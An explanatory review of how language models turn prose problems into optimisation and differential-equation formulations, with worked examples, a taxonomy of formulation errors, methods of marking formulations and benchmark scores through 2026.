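# Language models as formulators of optimisation and differential-equation models: the evidence and where they fail

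## What it means to turn a description into a mathematical model

Mathematical modelling means describing a real situation with equations and inequalities so that a calculation can answer a question about it. For example, a bakery may want to find the most profitable mix of loaves for tomorrow, or a doctor may want to know how much of a drug will remain in a patient's blood after six hours. In both cases, somebody has to decide which quantities matter, give them symbols, and write down how they limit or affect one another. The resulting model is called the formulation of the problem, and it consists of variables, equations and constraints, and an objective if there is something to maximise or minimise.

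Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt this work. The language model receives the problem in ordinary prose, picks the variables, writes the formulation in a form a computer can read, passes it to a solver (a program that computes the answer from the formulation), and reports the result. *LLMs for Mathematical Modeling* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from question to mathematical model to answer. Its solvers include COPT for optimisation, though Gurobi would also work, and functions such as solve_ivp from Python's SciPy library for differential equations.

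The solver does the arithmetic because the calculation is long, a single error can make the result wrong, and deterministic software runs the same algorithm the same way every time. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between reasoning in text and the exact algorithms that optimisation needs. Language models that try to work out the optimum in text lose accuracy as problems grow.

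Most current users of optimisation software are specialists. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of Gurobi's users in which 81% held advanced degrees, with nearly half specialising in operations research. But optimisation problems arise in supply chains, hospitals and air traffic management, often for people without that training. A depot manager can describe the trucks and deliveries well and still be unable to write the formulation. The manager also cannot check a formulation written by a language model, so the kinds of mistake the model makes matter as much as their number.

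### A workshop's week

A workshop makes cabinets and desks. Each cabinet earns $500 and takes 6 hours of cutting and 1 hour of varnishing. Each desk earns $400 and takes 4 hours of cutting and 2 hours of varnishing. Each week the workshop has 24 hours for cutting and 6 hours for varnishing, and customers buy at most 2 desks. What is the most the workshop can earn in a week?

The workshop must decide how many of each to make, so let x be the number of cabinets and y the number of desks. It wants to maximise 5x + 4y, measured in hundreds of dollars. Cutting time requires 6x + 4y ≤ 24, varnishing time requires x + 2y ≤ 6, the market requires y ≤ 2, and neither x nor y can be negative.

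This is a linear program (LP), a problem of maximising or minimising a linear function of variables subject to linear constraints. "Linear" means that the formulation only multiplies variables by fixed numbers and adds the results, so terms such as x² or xy cannot appear. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Linear Programming* explains that this assumes every cabinet earns the same amount and takes the same time to make, and that making desks does not change how long cabinets take. A workshop that gave a discount on large orders would need a different formulation.

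A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. The feasible plans fill a five-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5), (2, 2) and (0, 2), and a linear objective over such an area always reaches its maximum at a corner. The profits at these corners, in hundreds of dollars, are 0, 20, 21, 18 and 8. The maximum profit is therefore $2,100, from three cabinets and one and a half desks.

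The workshop cannot sell half a desk, so it needs a plan in whole units. Rounding is sometimes harmless, as in the same chapter's example of a car maker whose optimal plan is 150,000.4 cars. The chapter contrasts this with a plan to build 0.4 missile sites, where rounding matters. It also matters for the workshop. Rounding the desks down gives three cabinets and one desk, which earn 19. Rounding up gives three cabinets and two desks, which need 26 hours of cutting, more than the workshop has. The best plan in whole units is four cabinets and no desks, which earns 20 and cannot be reached by rounding 3 and 1.5.

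A linear program in which some of the variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Lecture notes from TU Darmstadt write the task as maximising c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where x is a list of n variables and the first p must be whole. If p equals n, as in the workshop, every variable must be whole, and the studies in this report usually call that case a MILP too. The textbook chapter *Integer Programming* gives assigning people, machines and vehicles as common reasons for requiring whole numbers. It also covers yes-or-no decisions, which become variables that can only be 0 or 1. In its example, a company will build a warehouse in a city only if it also builds a factory there. If w is 1 when the company builds the warehouse and f is 1 when it builds the factory, the condition becomes w ≤ f, a short constraint that a newcomer would not guess.

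The workshop with these particular numbers is an instance, or specific case, of a general problem type (planning production with limited resources). Xiao and colleagues call a formulation an abstract model if it has symbols in place of the numbers, and a concrete model if the numbers are filled in. A workshop with other prices and hours would be another instance of the same type, with the same abstract model.

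To reach a solver, the formulation has to become text in a fixed format. Huang and colleagues asked language models for optimisation problems in the .lp format, which stays close to the mathematics. The whole-unit workshop looks like this:

```
Maximize
 profit: 5 x + 4 y
Subject To
 cutting: 6 x + 4 y <= 24
 varnish: x + 2 y <= 6
 market: y <= 2
Generals
 x
 y
End
```

The lines under "Generals" declare x and y to be whole numbers. In this format, variables are non-negative by default.

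### A tank of salt water

Other problems concern how something changes. An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives a quantity's rate of change with respect to one independent variable, usually time. Solving it means finding the quantity from its rate of change and starting value.

A tank holds 1,000 litres of water with 15 kg of salt dissolved in it. Pure water enters at 10 litres a minute, and the mixture leaves at 12 litres a minute. How much salt remains after 20 minutes?

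Let Q(t) be the salt in kilograms after t minutes. The rate of change of Q, written Q′, is the rate at which salt enters minus the rate at which it leaves. Pure water brings in no salt. The rate at which salt leaves depends on how salty the mixture is, so the modeller needs an assumption that is not in the problem. In *Mixing Problems*, Trench explicitly assumes that stirring is instant, so the salt is always evenly spread. The salt in each litre is then Q divided by the current volume, and 12 litres leave every minute.

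The volume is not constant. The tank loses 2 litres a minute on balance, so after t minutes it holds 1000 − 2t litres, and the equation is

Q′ = −12Q / (1000 − 2t), with Q(0) = 15.

This one has an exact solution, Q(t) = 15(1 − t/500)⁶, valid until the tank runs dry at t = 500. After 20 minutes it gives 15 × 0.96⁶, or 11.74 kg. Most equations from practice have no such neat formula, and a numerical solver approximates the solution by advancing in small steps from the starting value. In Python the calculation takes a few lines:

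```
from scipy.integrate import solve_ivp

def rate(t, Q):
    return -12 * Q / (1000 - 2 * t)

result = solve_ivp(rate, [0, 20], [15], rtol=1e-8)
print(round(result.y[0, -1], 2))
```

The tank equation is first-order because it involves only the first derivative, Q′. A second-order equation involves a second derivative, the rate of change of a rate of change, such as acceleration. Huang and colleagues ask how far a car travels in 5 seconds if it starts from rest and accelerates at 1 m/s². One formulation is y″ = 1 with y′(0) = 0, where y is position. An equally good one is solving v′ = 1 with v(0) = 0, where v is speed, and then adding up the speed over the 5 seconds. Both give 12.5 metres. The second-order equation needs two starting values, but the question gives only the starting speed, so the modeller has to add y(0) = 0, which means measuring distance from where the car started.

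A system of ODEs describes how several quantities that affect one another change. If the tank drained into a second tank, the salt in the second would depend on the salt in the first, and the formulation would need two equations that the solver solves together.

### Structural errors

A structural error is a wrong or missing variable, constraint, objective or equation. If a language model omits the "Generals" lines from the workshop's file, the solver allows fractions of a desk and returns 21 instead of 20. Huang and colleagues list failure to recognise a variable's type among the most common modelling errors.

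The paper's own example shows how hard it can be to name an error correctly. It faults a route-planning file for declaring its variables as integers when they should be binary (0 or 1). But the file also limits every variable to between 0 and 1, so the integer variables are already binary. The actual error is that some constraints force the traveller to take all three roads out of the first city while another allows only one, so no route satisfies them all.

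Omitting a constraint does not always change the answer. Without y ≤ 2, the workshop's answer is still 21 (or 20 in whole units), because the best plan makes no more than two desks. Anyone who marks the formulation by comparing its final number with the correct one will pass it. The formulation is still wrong, and the error would show if the profit on a desk rose to $1,200. The correct answer would then be $3,400, from two cabinets and two desks, but the formulation without the limit would give $3,600 from three desks, one of which would not sell.

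In the tank problem, the tempting structural error is to treat the volume as constant and write Q′ = −12Q/1000. After 20 minutes this gives 11.80 kg of salt instead of 11.74, a difference of half a percent, so whether a marker catches the error depends on the tolerance. After 250 minutes, when the tank is half empty, it gives 0.75 kg instead of 0.23.

Experts make structural errors too. Xiao and colleagues open their survey with a power-station problem in which the running plants must keep enough spare capacity for a surge in demand. Their printed constraint sums maximum output minus current output over all plants, including those that are switched off. An idle 100-megawatt plant therefore counts as 100 megawatts of reserve, and a solver would accept the constraint without reporting an error.

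### Binding errors

Binding means putting each number from the problem into its correct place in the formulation. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, distinguish it from choosing the structure, using the example of a factory with three products. The catalyst is "whole-batch only", so it needs a whole-number variable, while the solvent does not because the factory can make it in any quantity. Choosing these variable types is part of the structure. Binding is placing values such as the 7.12 that a batch of catalyst contributes to the margin and the 5.99 hours it takes on the packaging line. This small problem has fourteen such values.

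Writing a model's structure and copying in its data are worth separating because they scale differently. A formulation for shipping goods from 5 depots has the same structure as one for 500, but each added depot brings more numbers that could be copied wrongly.

Suppose the language model copies the workshop's 6 hours of cutting per cabinet as 5. The constraint becomes 5x + 4y ≤ 24, whose left side is now identical to the profit, so the solver returns 24 instead of 21 for the divisible version. One plan that reaches 24 is four cabinets and one desk, which looks sensible but needs 28 hours of cutting when only 24 are available. If the model instead copies the 6 varnishing hours as 5, the result for the divisible version is 20.5, but the best plan in whole units is still four cabinets at 20, so binding errors, like structural ones, can go unnoticed in the answer.

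A formulation can also use a correct number in the wrong role. Using the inflow of 10 litres where the tank equation needs the outflow of 12 gives 12.23 kg. *SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes a capacitor that starts at 10 volts and discharges with a time constant of 2 seconds. The right equation is V′ = −V/2. Someone who mistakes the time constant for a rate writes V′ = −2V and gets 0.18 volts after two seconds instead of 3.68.

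The two kinds of error are sometimes hard to tell apart. A result of 12.28 kg for the tank comes from Q′ = −10Q/1000, but it is unclear from the result alone whether the language model assumed equal flows in and out, which is a structural error, or copied the wrong flow and also failed to account for the shrinking volume.

### Code errors and the choice of solver

A code error is a mistake in the program or file that expresses a correct formulation. According to Huang and colleagues, the .lp format requires all the variables to be on the left of an inequality, so a file with x <= 20 - y fails even though it means the same as x + y <= 20. To separate these errors from modelling errors, they had a language model repair the broken files. They showed it the code (and, for Python, the error message) but not the original problem, so it could fix the syntax but had no way to rethink the formulation.

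That works for errors that stop the program, but some errors don't. SciPy has two common ODE functions. By default, solve_ivp expects the rate function to take time first, while odeint expects it to take the quantity first. If the tank code defines its rate with Q before t and then calls solve_ivp, the program runs without an error but swaps salt and time. It prints 12.53 kg, which looks plausible for a tank that began with 15 kg.

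The remaining choice is the solver. It hardly matters for the workshop, since Gurobi and COPT can read the same file, but it can matter a great deal for differential equations. An explicit method computes the next value directly from the current one, while an implicit method solves an equation for the next value, which takes more computation per step but is usually more stable. Gaonkar and colleagues note that experts first ask whether a problem is stiff, meaning that an explicit method would need extremely small steps to stay stable, and pick the method accordingly.

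The equation y′ = −1000y is the simplest case that shows why. Its solution drops to almost nothing at once. With steps of 0.01, the simplest explicit method (Euler's) multiplies the value by 1 − 1000 × 0.01, or −9, at every step, so a starting value of 1 grows to about 3.5 billion after ten steps. The implicit version of the same method divides by 11 at every step, so the value correctly approaches zero. The tank is far from having this problem because its salt falls by only about 1.2% a minute, and any standard method works.

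SciPy's default method is explicit, but it gives some protection by shrinking its steps until the estimated error is acceptable, so on a stiff problem it usually runs very slowly. If a language model writes its own stepping loop with a fixed step, that protection is missing, and the output can be nonsense even when the equation and numbers are right and the code has no bugs.

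## How a formulation is marked right or wrong

Marking is not simple, because a problem can have more than one correct formulation. The car problem has two, one in terms of position and one in terms of speed, and no equation in the first appears in the second. Formulations of optimisation problems vary even more. The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and any formulation of it has to rule out plans that consist of several separate loops. In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) compare two standard ways of doing this, both correct. One adds a constraint for every group of cities that could form its own loop, and the number of such groups grows exponentially with the number of cities. The other adds a variable for each city's position on the trip and needs far fewer constraints.

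An expert can see when two formulations are equivalent, but a benchmark that tests twenty language models on a thousand problems needs a program to mark the answers.

### Matching the text

The NL4Opt competition, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, compared the mathematical statements themselves. According to Huang and colleagues, the organisers standardised the variable names and then checked each declaration (an objective or a constraint) against the reference. This method catches errors that leave the answer unchanged. For example, if a workshop formulation omits y ≤ 2, the missing constraint counts as an error even if the profit is correct.

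A comparison with standardised names can mark a correct formulation wrong because it is written in an unexpected form. The two car formulations, for example, would not match each other. Huang and colleagues also object that the comparison doesn't test the choice of variables, which they consider an important part of modelling.

### Matching the answer

Huang and colleagues instead mark the numerical answer a formulation produces. In Mamo, their benchmark of 1,209 optimisation and ODE problems, a solver runs the language model's formulation and a script compares the result with the reference answer. Both car formulations give 12.5 metres, so both pass. This method only works if each problem has a single numerical answer, so the ODE questions ask for a value at one moment and the optimisation questions ask for the best achievable value.

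The script also needs a tolerance. If A is the reference answer, with n decimal places, and B is the computed one, Mamo counts B as correct if

|B − A| / |A| < 10⁻⁴, or |B − A| < min(10⁻ⁿ, 10⁻²).

The first condition matters for large numbers, so 1,000,001 passes when the reference answer is 1,000,000. The second matters for very small ones, so 0.0000011 passes when the reference answer is 0.000001. An answer of 0.12 fails both when the reference answer is 0.1. The script printed in the paper departs from this rule when the reference answer is zero. It multiplies the difference by 10⁻⁴ and checks that the product is below 10⁻⁴, so anything between −1 and 1 passes.

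OPT-Engine, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, requires a relative error below 10⁻³. If the reference answer is $1 million, a formulation whose answer is off by $900 passes, while Mamo's limit is $100. Samanjata and colleagues (September 2026) allow a 5% error.

In the tank problem, the mark depends on the rule. The constant-volume equation is 0.5% off after 20 minutes, so it fails under Mamo's rule and OPT-Engine's but passes at 5%. Two other wrong versions also pass at 5%, one that uses the inflow in place of the outflow (12.23 kg, 4.2% too high) and Q′ = −10Q/1000 (12.28 kg, 4.6% too high). The mark also depends on the time set in the question. After two hours the constant-volume equation would be 23% too high and would fail even at 5%.

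A strict rule can fail a correct formulation. Suppose the question asks for three significant figures and the reference answer is 11.7. A program with the right equation but no rounding step prints 11.74 and fails, because Mamo's absolute tolerance is never looser than 0.01. Huang and colleagues tested how much this margin affects the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When they made the absolute tolerance nine times as wide, its ODE score rose from 50.9% to 61.9%, while its scores on linear programs did not change. It is unclear how many of the extra passes were deserved, since the constant-volume tank would also pass with a tolerance of 0.09.

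### Right answers from wrong formulations

No tolerance helps with the workshop formulation that omits y ≤ 2, which still returns exactly 21 and is marked right. The limit on desks is slack, meaning that it has room to spare at the optimum. Deleting a slack constraint from a linear program never changes the optimal value. (In a problem with whole-number variables it sometimes does.)

A wrong formulation usually differs from the right one in one or two places, so it may reach the right answer more often than a random guess would. Huang and colleagues argue that lucky passes are rare, but their estimates are for guessing an answer to within 0.01, which they put at about 2.9% for their ODE problems and 7.3% for their linear programs. To demonstrate that a small change in the formulation changes the answer, their paper maximises x + y and then x − y under the same constraints. The optimal values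 are 15 and 10 (the paper prints 10 and 0), so changing the objective does change the answer. But two of the constraints, x + y ≤ 20 and x ≥ y, could be deleted from either version without changing its optimum, so a formulation that omitted them would still give the right answer.

Gao and colleagues have a better defence for their benchmark, Text2Opt-Bench. They generate the coefficients at random from a continuous range, so a wrong formulation is very unlikely to reproduce the optimal value by accident. They also make sure that every instance has a feasible solution, because a wrong formulation of an infeasible instance could also return "infeasible" and be marked right.

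This works against errors that move the optimum, such as copying 6 hours as 5, but not against leaving out a slack constraint. If a cabinet earned $503.17 and a desk $398.64, the best weekly profit would be $2,107.47 with or without the limit on desks. *OptArgus* (2026), a system for detecting errors in formulations, covers other ways to match by accident, such as weakening "exactly two" to "at most two", dropping a whole-number requirement that the optimum happens to satisfy, or omitting a term of the objective that is zero for the numbers tested.

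Answer matching can also mark a correct formulation wrong. If the workshop's objective is written in hundreds of dollars, its optimal value is 21, and a script with 2,100 as its reference answer rejects it. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, prove that multiplying an objective by a positive number is harmless, because the best plan stays the same. Whether the rejection is a mistake depends on whether the script is meant to mark the formulation or the reply to the customer's question. Wrong reference answers also cause correct work to be rejected, and in some benchmarks they do so often.

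Checking the plan instead of the objective value avoids the problem of the objective's scale. *ConstraintBench* (2026), which asks language models for solutions rather than formulations, tests each proposed plan against every constraint and recalculates the objective from the plan. It accepts a feasible plan whose objective is within 0.1% of the optimum. In the workshop example, this check would accept the formulation with its objective in hundreds of dollars and reject the plan of four cabinets and one desk, which needs 28 hours of cutting. It would still accept the formulation without the limit on desks, because that formulation gives the right plan.

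### Separating code errors from modelling errors

If the solver cannot read the file, even a correct formulation produces no answer, and answer matching counts it as wrong. Mamo's repair step, which the paper calls a "code modifier", is meant to prevent this by having a language model fix the syntax without seeing the problem. Huang and colleagues ran the benchmark three ways: with no repair, with each model repairing its own files, and with GPT-4 repairing every model's files.

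Repairing the code made a large difference for models that were poor at writing it. Only 37% of the ODE programs from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, ran at first, but 94% ran after GPT-4 repaired them. GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on first-order equations rose from 16% to 45%, so many of its apparent modelling failures were coding failures. The ranking of the models changed little, and Huang and colleagues conclude that format errors have minimal impact.

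GPT-4o's score on the harder optimisation problems rose from 22.8% to 31.3% once it could repair its own files. Some correct formulations are probably still marked wrong, because the benchmark allows only one repair per file, and in a separate test GPT-4 fixed 74 of 136 broken optimisation files in one attempt.

Many studies report the execution rate, the share of outputs that run, alongside accuracy, because low accuracy with a low execution rate may be a coding problem. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, wrote code that ran for only 23% of their knapsack problems (choosing which items to pack under a weight limit). After further training with feedback from a solver, its code ran for 99.6%.

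A high execution rate is weak evidence that the formulations are correct. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case from a study called ReLoop. On problems built by combining several requirements, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote programs that the solver could solve 91.1% of the time, but its formulations were correct only 0.5% of the time.

Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, measured the same gap on 173 problems, each worded in two ways. They compared each generated formulation with the reference in exact arithmetic and counted the programs that ran but provably differed from the reference in at least one respect.

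| Model | Usable programs, of 346 | Usable but provably different |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 334 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 196 | 25 |

The last column is a minimum, because the system often could not reach a verdict. The models differed much more in how often they produced a usable file than in the next step. When a file was usable, the system could match its variables to the reference's in 83% to 84% of cases for all three models.

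### Scoring the parts

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, score variables, constraints and objective separately. For constraints, precision is the share of generated constraints that belong in the formulation, and recall is the share of required constraints that the language model generated. The workshop formulation without y ≤ 2 has perfect precision but a recall of two thirds, counting the cutting, varnishing and market constraints as required. They also use a root mean squared error to compare the numerical values of a generated objective or constraint with those of the reference for the same values of the variables. This is meant to expose a wrong coefficient or sign in a constraint that otherwise looks right.

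In one aircraft-assignment problem, the language model's formulation gave exactly the optimal value even though it included only two of the four required constraints. It left out the capacity limit and the requirement that the variables be 0 or 1, and it added a constraint that the variables be non-negative.

Scoring by parts shows where an error lies, which answer matching cannot do. Like NL4Opt's method, though, it depends on one reference formulation. If the reference for the travelling-salesman problem uses position variables, a correct formulation without them would lose marks for missing variables and for constraints that do not match.

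Cruder versions of the idea can mislead. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) reports three scores. The first compares the numbers of sets, parameters, variables, constraints and objectives with the reference's, so a formulation with the right number of wrong constraints can still get full marks. The second runs the formulation and gives partial credit for closeness. The workshop formulation with 5 hours of cutting instead of 6 returns 24 instead of 21 and would score 0.86. An average of such scores is not the share of problems solved, so it cannot be compared with an accuracy from Mamo. The third is a grade from 0 to 10 by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that can itself make formulation errors.

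### Testing for equivalence

The most demanding approach tests whether two formulations represent the same problem. This requires a definition of equivalence, and equal optimal values are not an adequate one. *SOVER* (2026) calls two formulations equivalent if some mapping between their feasible plans carries the best plans of one onto the best plans of the other. By this definition, the workshop in dollars and the workshop in hundreds of dollars are equivalent. *ORGEval* (2025) adds that the mapping must work for every set of numbers the problem could have. This condition separates the workshop with a limit on desks from the workshop without one, because their best plans differ when the profit on a desk is $1,200.

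*ORGEval* approximates the test by turning each formulation into a graph and comparing the graphs. This is efficient, but it can reject equivalent formulations. Zhu and Xu ran their own implementation and found that it rejected 51 pairs across the three models whose formulations provably allowed the same plans.

EquivaMap has a language model propose a mapping between the variables of two formulations, then solves one instance and checks that the best plan of one formulation maps to a best plan of the other. This can miss errors that appear only in other instances. Robbins and colleagues give an example from EvoCut, which had proposed an extra constraint to speed up solving the travelling salesman problem. The constraint forbids triangular loops through the first city, which is harmless with four or more cities, but with three the only possible trip is a triangle, so the constraint rules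 it out.

FLARE, their own method, tries to prove that two formulations are equivalent for all instances. A language-model agent translates both into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. It then tries to prove that every feasible plan of each formulation can be turned into a feasible plan of the other, with the order of the objective values preserved. In a test with Claude Opus 5 on 54 pairs of formulations, FLARE proved equivalence for all 42 equivalent pairs and none of the other 12, at an average cost of $1.18 and about seven minutes per pair. Opus 5 also judged every pair correctly, in about 14 seconds, when given the same definition of equivalence in an ordinary prompt, without a proof.

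These results depend on the model and on careful preparation. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, accuracy fell to 79.6% because it failed to find proofs for some valid pairs. In the version without proofs, accuracy fell for every model when the prompt did not spell out the problem's unstated assumptions and left the model to supply its own. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 96% to 76%. This is a serious limit because real descriptions leave a lot unstated.

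All of these tests need a correct reference formulation, which a company with a new problem does not have. Li and Hai test a formulation without one, by changing the numbers in the problem and checking that the optimum moves in the right direction. If more varnishing time lowers the workshop's maximum profit, for example, the formulation is wrong. Their tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct formulations. ReLoop's version, which raises an alarm if pushing a limit to an extreme moves the optimum by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of the same formulations. In the workshop problem, banning desks lowers the maximum profit from 21 to 20, or 4.8%, so ReLoop's test would flag a correct formulation as missing the limit. Avoiding false alarms lets many errors through, however. Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of planted errors of the main types, and 40.4% of planted errors that left the optimal value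 unchanged.

### How often answer matching is wrong

Several groups have checked answer matching against a better judge, and their results vary widely with the material. The most direct check comes from robust optimisation, which looks for plans that remain feasible when the data are uncertain. In *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), three experts audited 128 outputs, half from an unaided language model and half from the study's own method. The unaided model produced 58 outputs with the right value, 3 of which were structurally wrong. The study's method produced 62, and none were structurally wrong. The study's method therefore led by 6.3 percentage points under answer matching and by 10.9 under expert review. Two outputs with correct mathematics also failed on the value, possibly because of mistakes in the code written afterwards.

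Zhu and Xu found no false passes under answer matching, but they had few chances to catch one. Of the 571 cases their system got far enough to examine, it could decide whether the two formulations allowed the same plans in only 246, and it found a difference in 13.

Comparing optimal values did far worse on the 54 pairs tested by Robbins and colleagues, where it passed 7 of the 12 invalid formulations and failed 2 of the 42 valid ones. The two valid formulations failed because their objectives had been rescaled. Three of the invalid ones passed because their extra constraints, like EvoCut's, leave the optimal value unchanged on the tested instance. Robbins and colleagues chose the pairs to be difficult, so 7 in 12 does not estimate how often the comparison misses a language model's ordinary mistakes.

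The experts' audit of robust-optimisation outputs is a better guide to how much false passes inflate accuracy scores. It covers only one kind of problem, but it suggests an inflation of a few percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between 30% and 80%, but enough to reverse the order of two methods that score within a few points of each other. False passes could well be more common in large industrial formulations, which have more constraints that might be slack, but none of these studies measured the rate there.

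## Scores on textbook optimisation problems

Most papers in this field test language models on the same eight sets of word problems and mark the results by answer matching. Most of the problems are small. To compare the sets, Xiao and colleagues had a language model formulate every problem in seven of them and added up the variables and constraints in each formulation. The workshop problem, with two variables and three constraints, would score 5.

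| Set | Problems when published | Variables plus constraints | Problems in 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt (test part) | 289 | 5.6 | 213 or 245 |
| NLP4LP | 269 | 5.6 | 178 |
| Mamo EasyLP | 652 | 7.1 | 545 or 642 |
| Mamo ComplexLP | 211 | 13.4 | 111 or 203 |
| ComplexOR | 37 | 6.0 | 18 |
| IndustryOR | 100 | 14.1 | 100 |
| OptiBench | 605 | 7.5 | 605 |
| OptMATH | 166 | not measured | 166 |

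Many of the 2026 problem counts are lower because researchers have removed faulty problems, and different teams have removed different ones. Where the last column gives two numbers, the smaller is the size of the copy used in *From Soliloquy to Agora* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), and the larger is the size of the copy described in *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026).

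### What the problems look like

NL4Opt has 1,101 linear programs, and the organisers of the 2022 competition kept 289 of them for testing. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (Zhang, 2025), an undergraduate dissertation, gives a typical example. An office-supply company earns $200 on a colour printer and $70 on a black-and-white one. One team can make up to 20 colour printers a day, another can make up to 30 black-and-white ones, and both kinds need the same machine, which can handle 35 printers a day. The best plan is to make 20 colour printers and 15 black-and-white ones, which earns $5,050 a day. The text states each constraint in a separate clause, so a language model can translate the problem almost phrase by phrase.

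NLP4LP consists of linear and mixed-integer programs from textbooks and lecture notes, on topics such as scheduling and production planning. Its descriptions leave out the numbers, which are given separately. ComplexOR has the same layout but only 37 problems, from research papers, textbooks and companies. According to Zhang, three operations-research specialists spent about a month writing its formulations and tested the code for each problem on at least five cases. It includes lot-sizing problems, in which a factory decides how much to make in each period and pays a set-up cost whenever it starts a run. ComplexOR's low constraint count in the table may understate its difficulty, because a capacity limit that applies in every period can count as a single constraint when the description does not fix the number of periods.

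IndustryOR's problems come from manufacturing, logistics, finance and energy. A typical one asks for a plan over several periods, and some of them give their data in tables. A few are nonlinear, as are some of the problems in OptiBench. (Another benchmark has the name OptiBench too, and some papers, including that of Lin and colleagues, call this one ReSocratic.)

In one OptiBench problem, the task is to find the cheapest mixture of two brands of paint that meets requirements for dye and thinner. The minimum cost is $68.06 if the buyer can buy part of a can and $78.00 if the buyer must buy whole cans. The problem statement doesn't specify which applies, but Lin and colleagues treat whole cans as the intended reading because paint is sold that way.

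OptMATH has the longest descriptions and the hardest structures, including job-shop scheduling and the scheduling of aircraft landings. In one example from its companion training set, the task is to find the shortest round trip through six cities, where the distance from A to B can differ from the distance from B to A. The text gives all thirty distances and describes the constraints that stop the route from splitting into separate loops. A language model therefore has few modelling decisions to make and mainly has to match each distance to the right pair of cities.

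Papers disagree about who wrote many of these problems. *JOR-Bench* (Jinnai, 2026) describes OptiBench as problems that people collected from textbooks and OptMATH as synthetic. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes OptiBench as synthetic, and *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* attributes OptMATH to human experts.

### How Mamo's authors built and reviewed its problems

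Huang and colleagues adapted some of Mamo's problems from textbooks, changing the setting where necessary. For others, they wrote a formulation with random numbers, computed its answer, and had GPT-4 make up a real-life story to fit it.

EasyLP is at high-school level. The worked example in the benchmark's prompt illustrates the style. A company makes products X and Y for $50 and $10 a unit. "Twice the number of units produced from product X", plus the units of Y, cannot exceed 200, a constraint worded almost as an inequality. Four times the units of X plus the units of Y must also be at least 50. The cheapest plan is to make 50 units of Y and none of X, for $500.

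ComplexLP contains standard undergraduate-level problems such as maximum flow, which means finding the most that can pass through a network from a source to a sink when every link has a limited capacity. The problem text describes the network, and the modeller has to know that whatever enters an intermediate point must also leave it.

The review found 12 invalid problems, 26 wrong answers and 6 misleading descriptions among the 688 candidate problems for EasyLP. The team removed 36 of these 44 problems and corrected the other 8. In ComplexLP, 40 of the 211 problems had a wrong reference formulation, and the team corrected them all. For example, two constraints in the maximum-flow problem had the wrong sign, so the formulation measured the flow from the sink back to the source. Four student reviewers later checked a sample of 50 problems independently, but all 50 were about differential equations.

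### Scores in 2024

Huang and colleagues gave each language model three worked examples and asked for an .lp file. The table shows the share of correct answers before any files were repaired, and the share of files across both sets that ran.

| Model | EasyLP (%) | ComplexLP (%) | Files that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 22.8 | 92.9 |
| o1-preview | 80.2 | 36.0 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 86.2 | 34.1 | 92.6 |
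| Qwen-2.5-72B | 89.4 | 11.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81.3 | 9.5 | 88.0 |

When the strong models failed, they usually wrote a file that ran but gave the wrong result. GPT-4o got 246 of the 863 problems wrong, but only 61 of its files failed to run, so at least 185 of its failures were of this kind. o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, got 264 wrong, and only 19 of its files failed to run.

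EasyLP did little to distinguish the models. GPT-3.5-turbo scored higher on it than o1-preview, although o1-preview was almost four times as accurate on ComplexLP. Huang and colleagues rule out coding ability as the cause of o1-preview's lower EasyLP score, since nearly all of its files ran, but they have no other explanation. The worked examples affected scores more than most differences between models did. GPT-4's score on EasyLP rose from 66.6% without them to 86.5% with them.

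### Scores in 2026

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published scores for much newer models on six of the eight sets. Each model had one attempt per problem, and its answer had to be within one part in a million of the reference answer, a tolerance a hundred times stricter than Mamo's. The six sets don't include NLP4LP or ComplexOR, so the table adds three models from an April paper by Lin and colleagues. That paper used a 5% tolerance and smaller copies of several sets, so its scores are not comparable with the September ones.

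| Model | Date | NL4Opt | EasyLP | ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OptMATH | OptiBench | NLP4LP | ComplexOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Sept | 95.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 67.0 | 40.4 | 69.6 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Sept | 92.2 | 94.2 | 93.1 | 64.0 | 60.2 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sept | 90.2 | 91.6 | 93.0 | 67.0 | 51.8 | 66.1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Sept | 95.5 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 63.0 | 49.4 | 66.9 | – | – |
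| Qwen3.5-397B | Sept | 94.7 | 91.4 | 81.3 | 64.0 | 42.2 | 65.5 | – | – |
| o3 | April | 78.4 | 93.9 | 63.1 | 70.0 | – | 84.4 | 93.8 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | April | 82.6 | 87.9 | 52.3 | 63.0 | – | 89.6 | 94.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | April | 77.5 | 90.3 | 59.5 | 67.0 | – | 83.9 | 87.6 | 66.7 |

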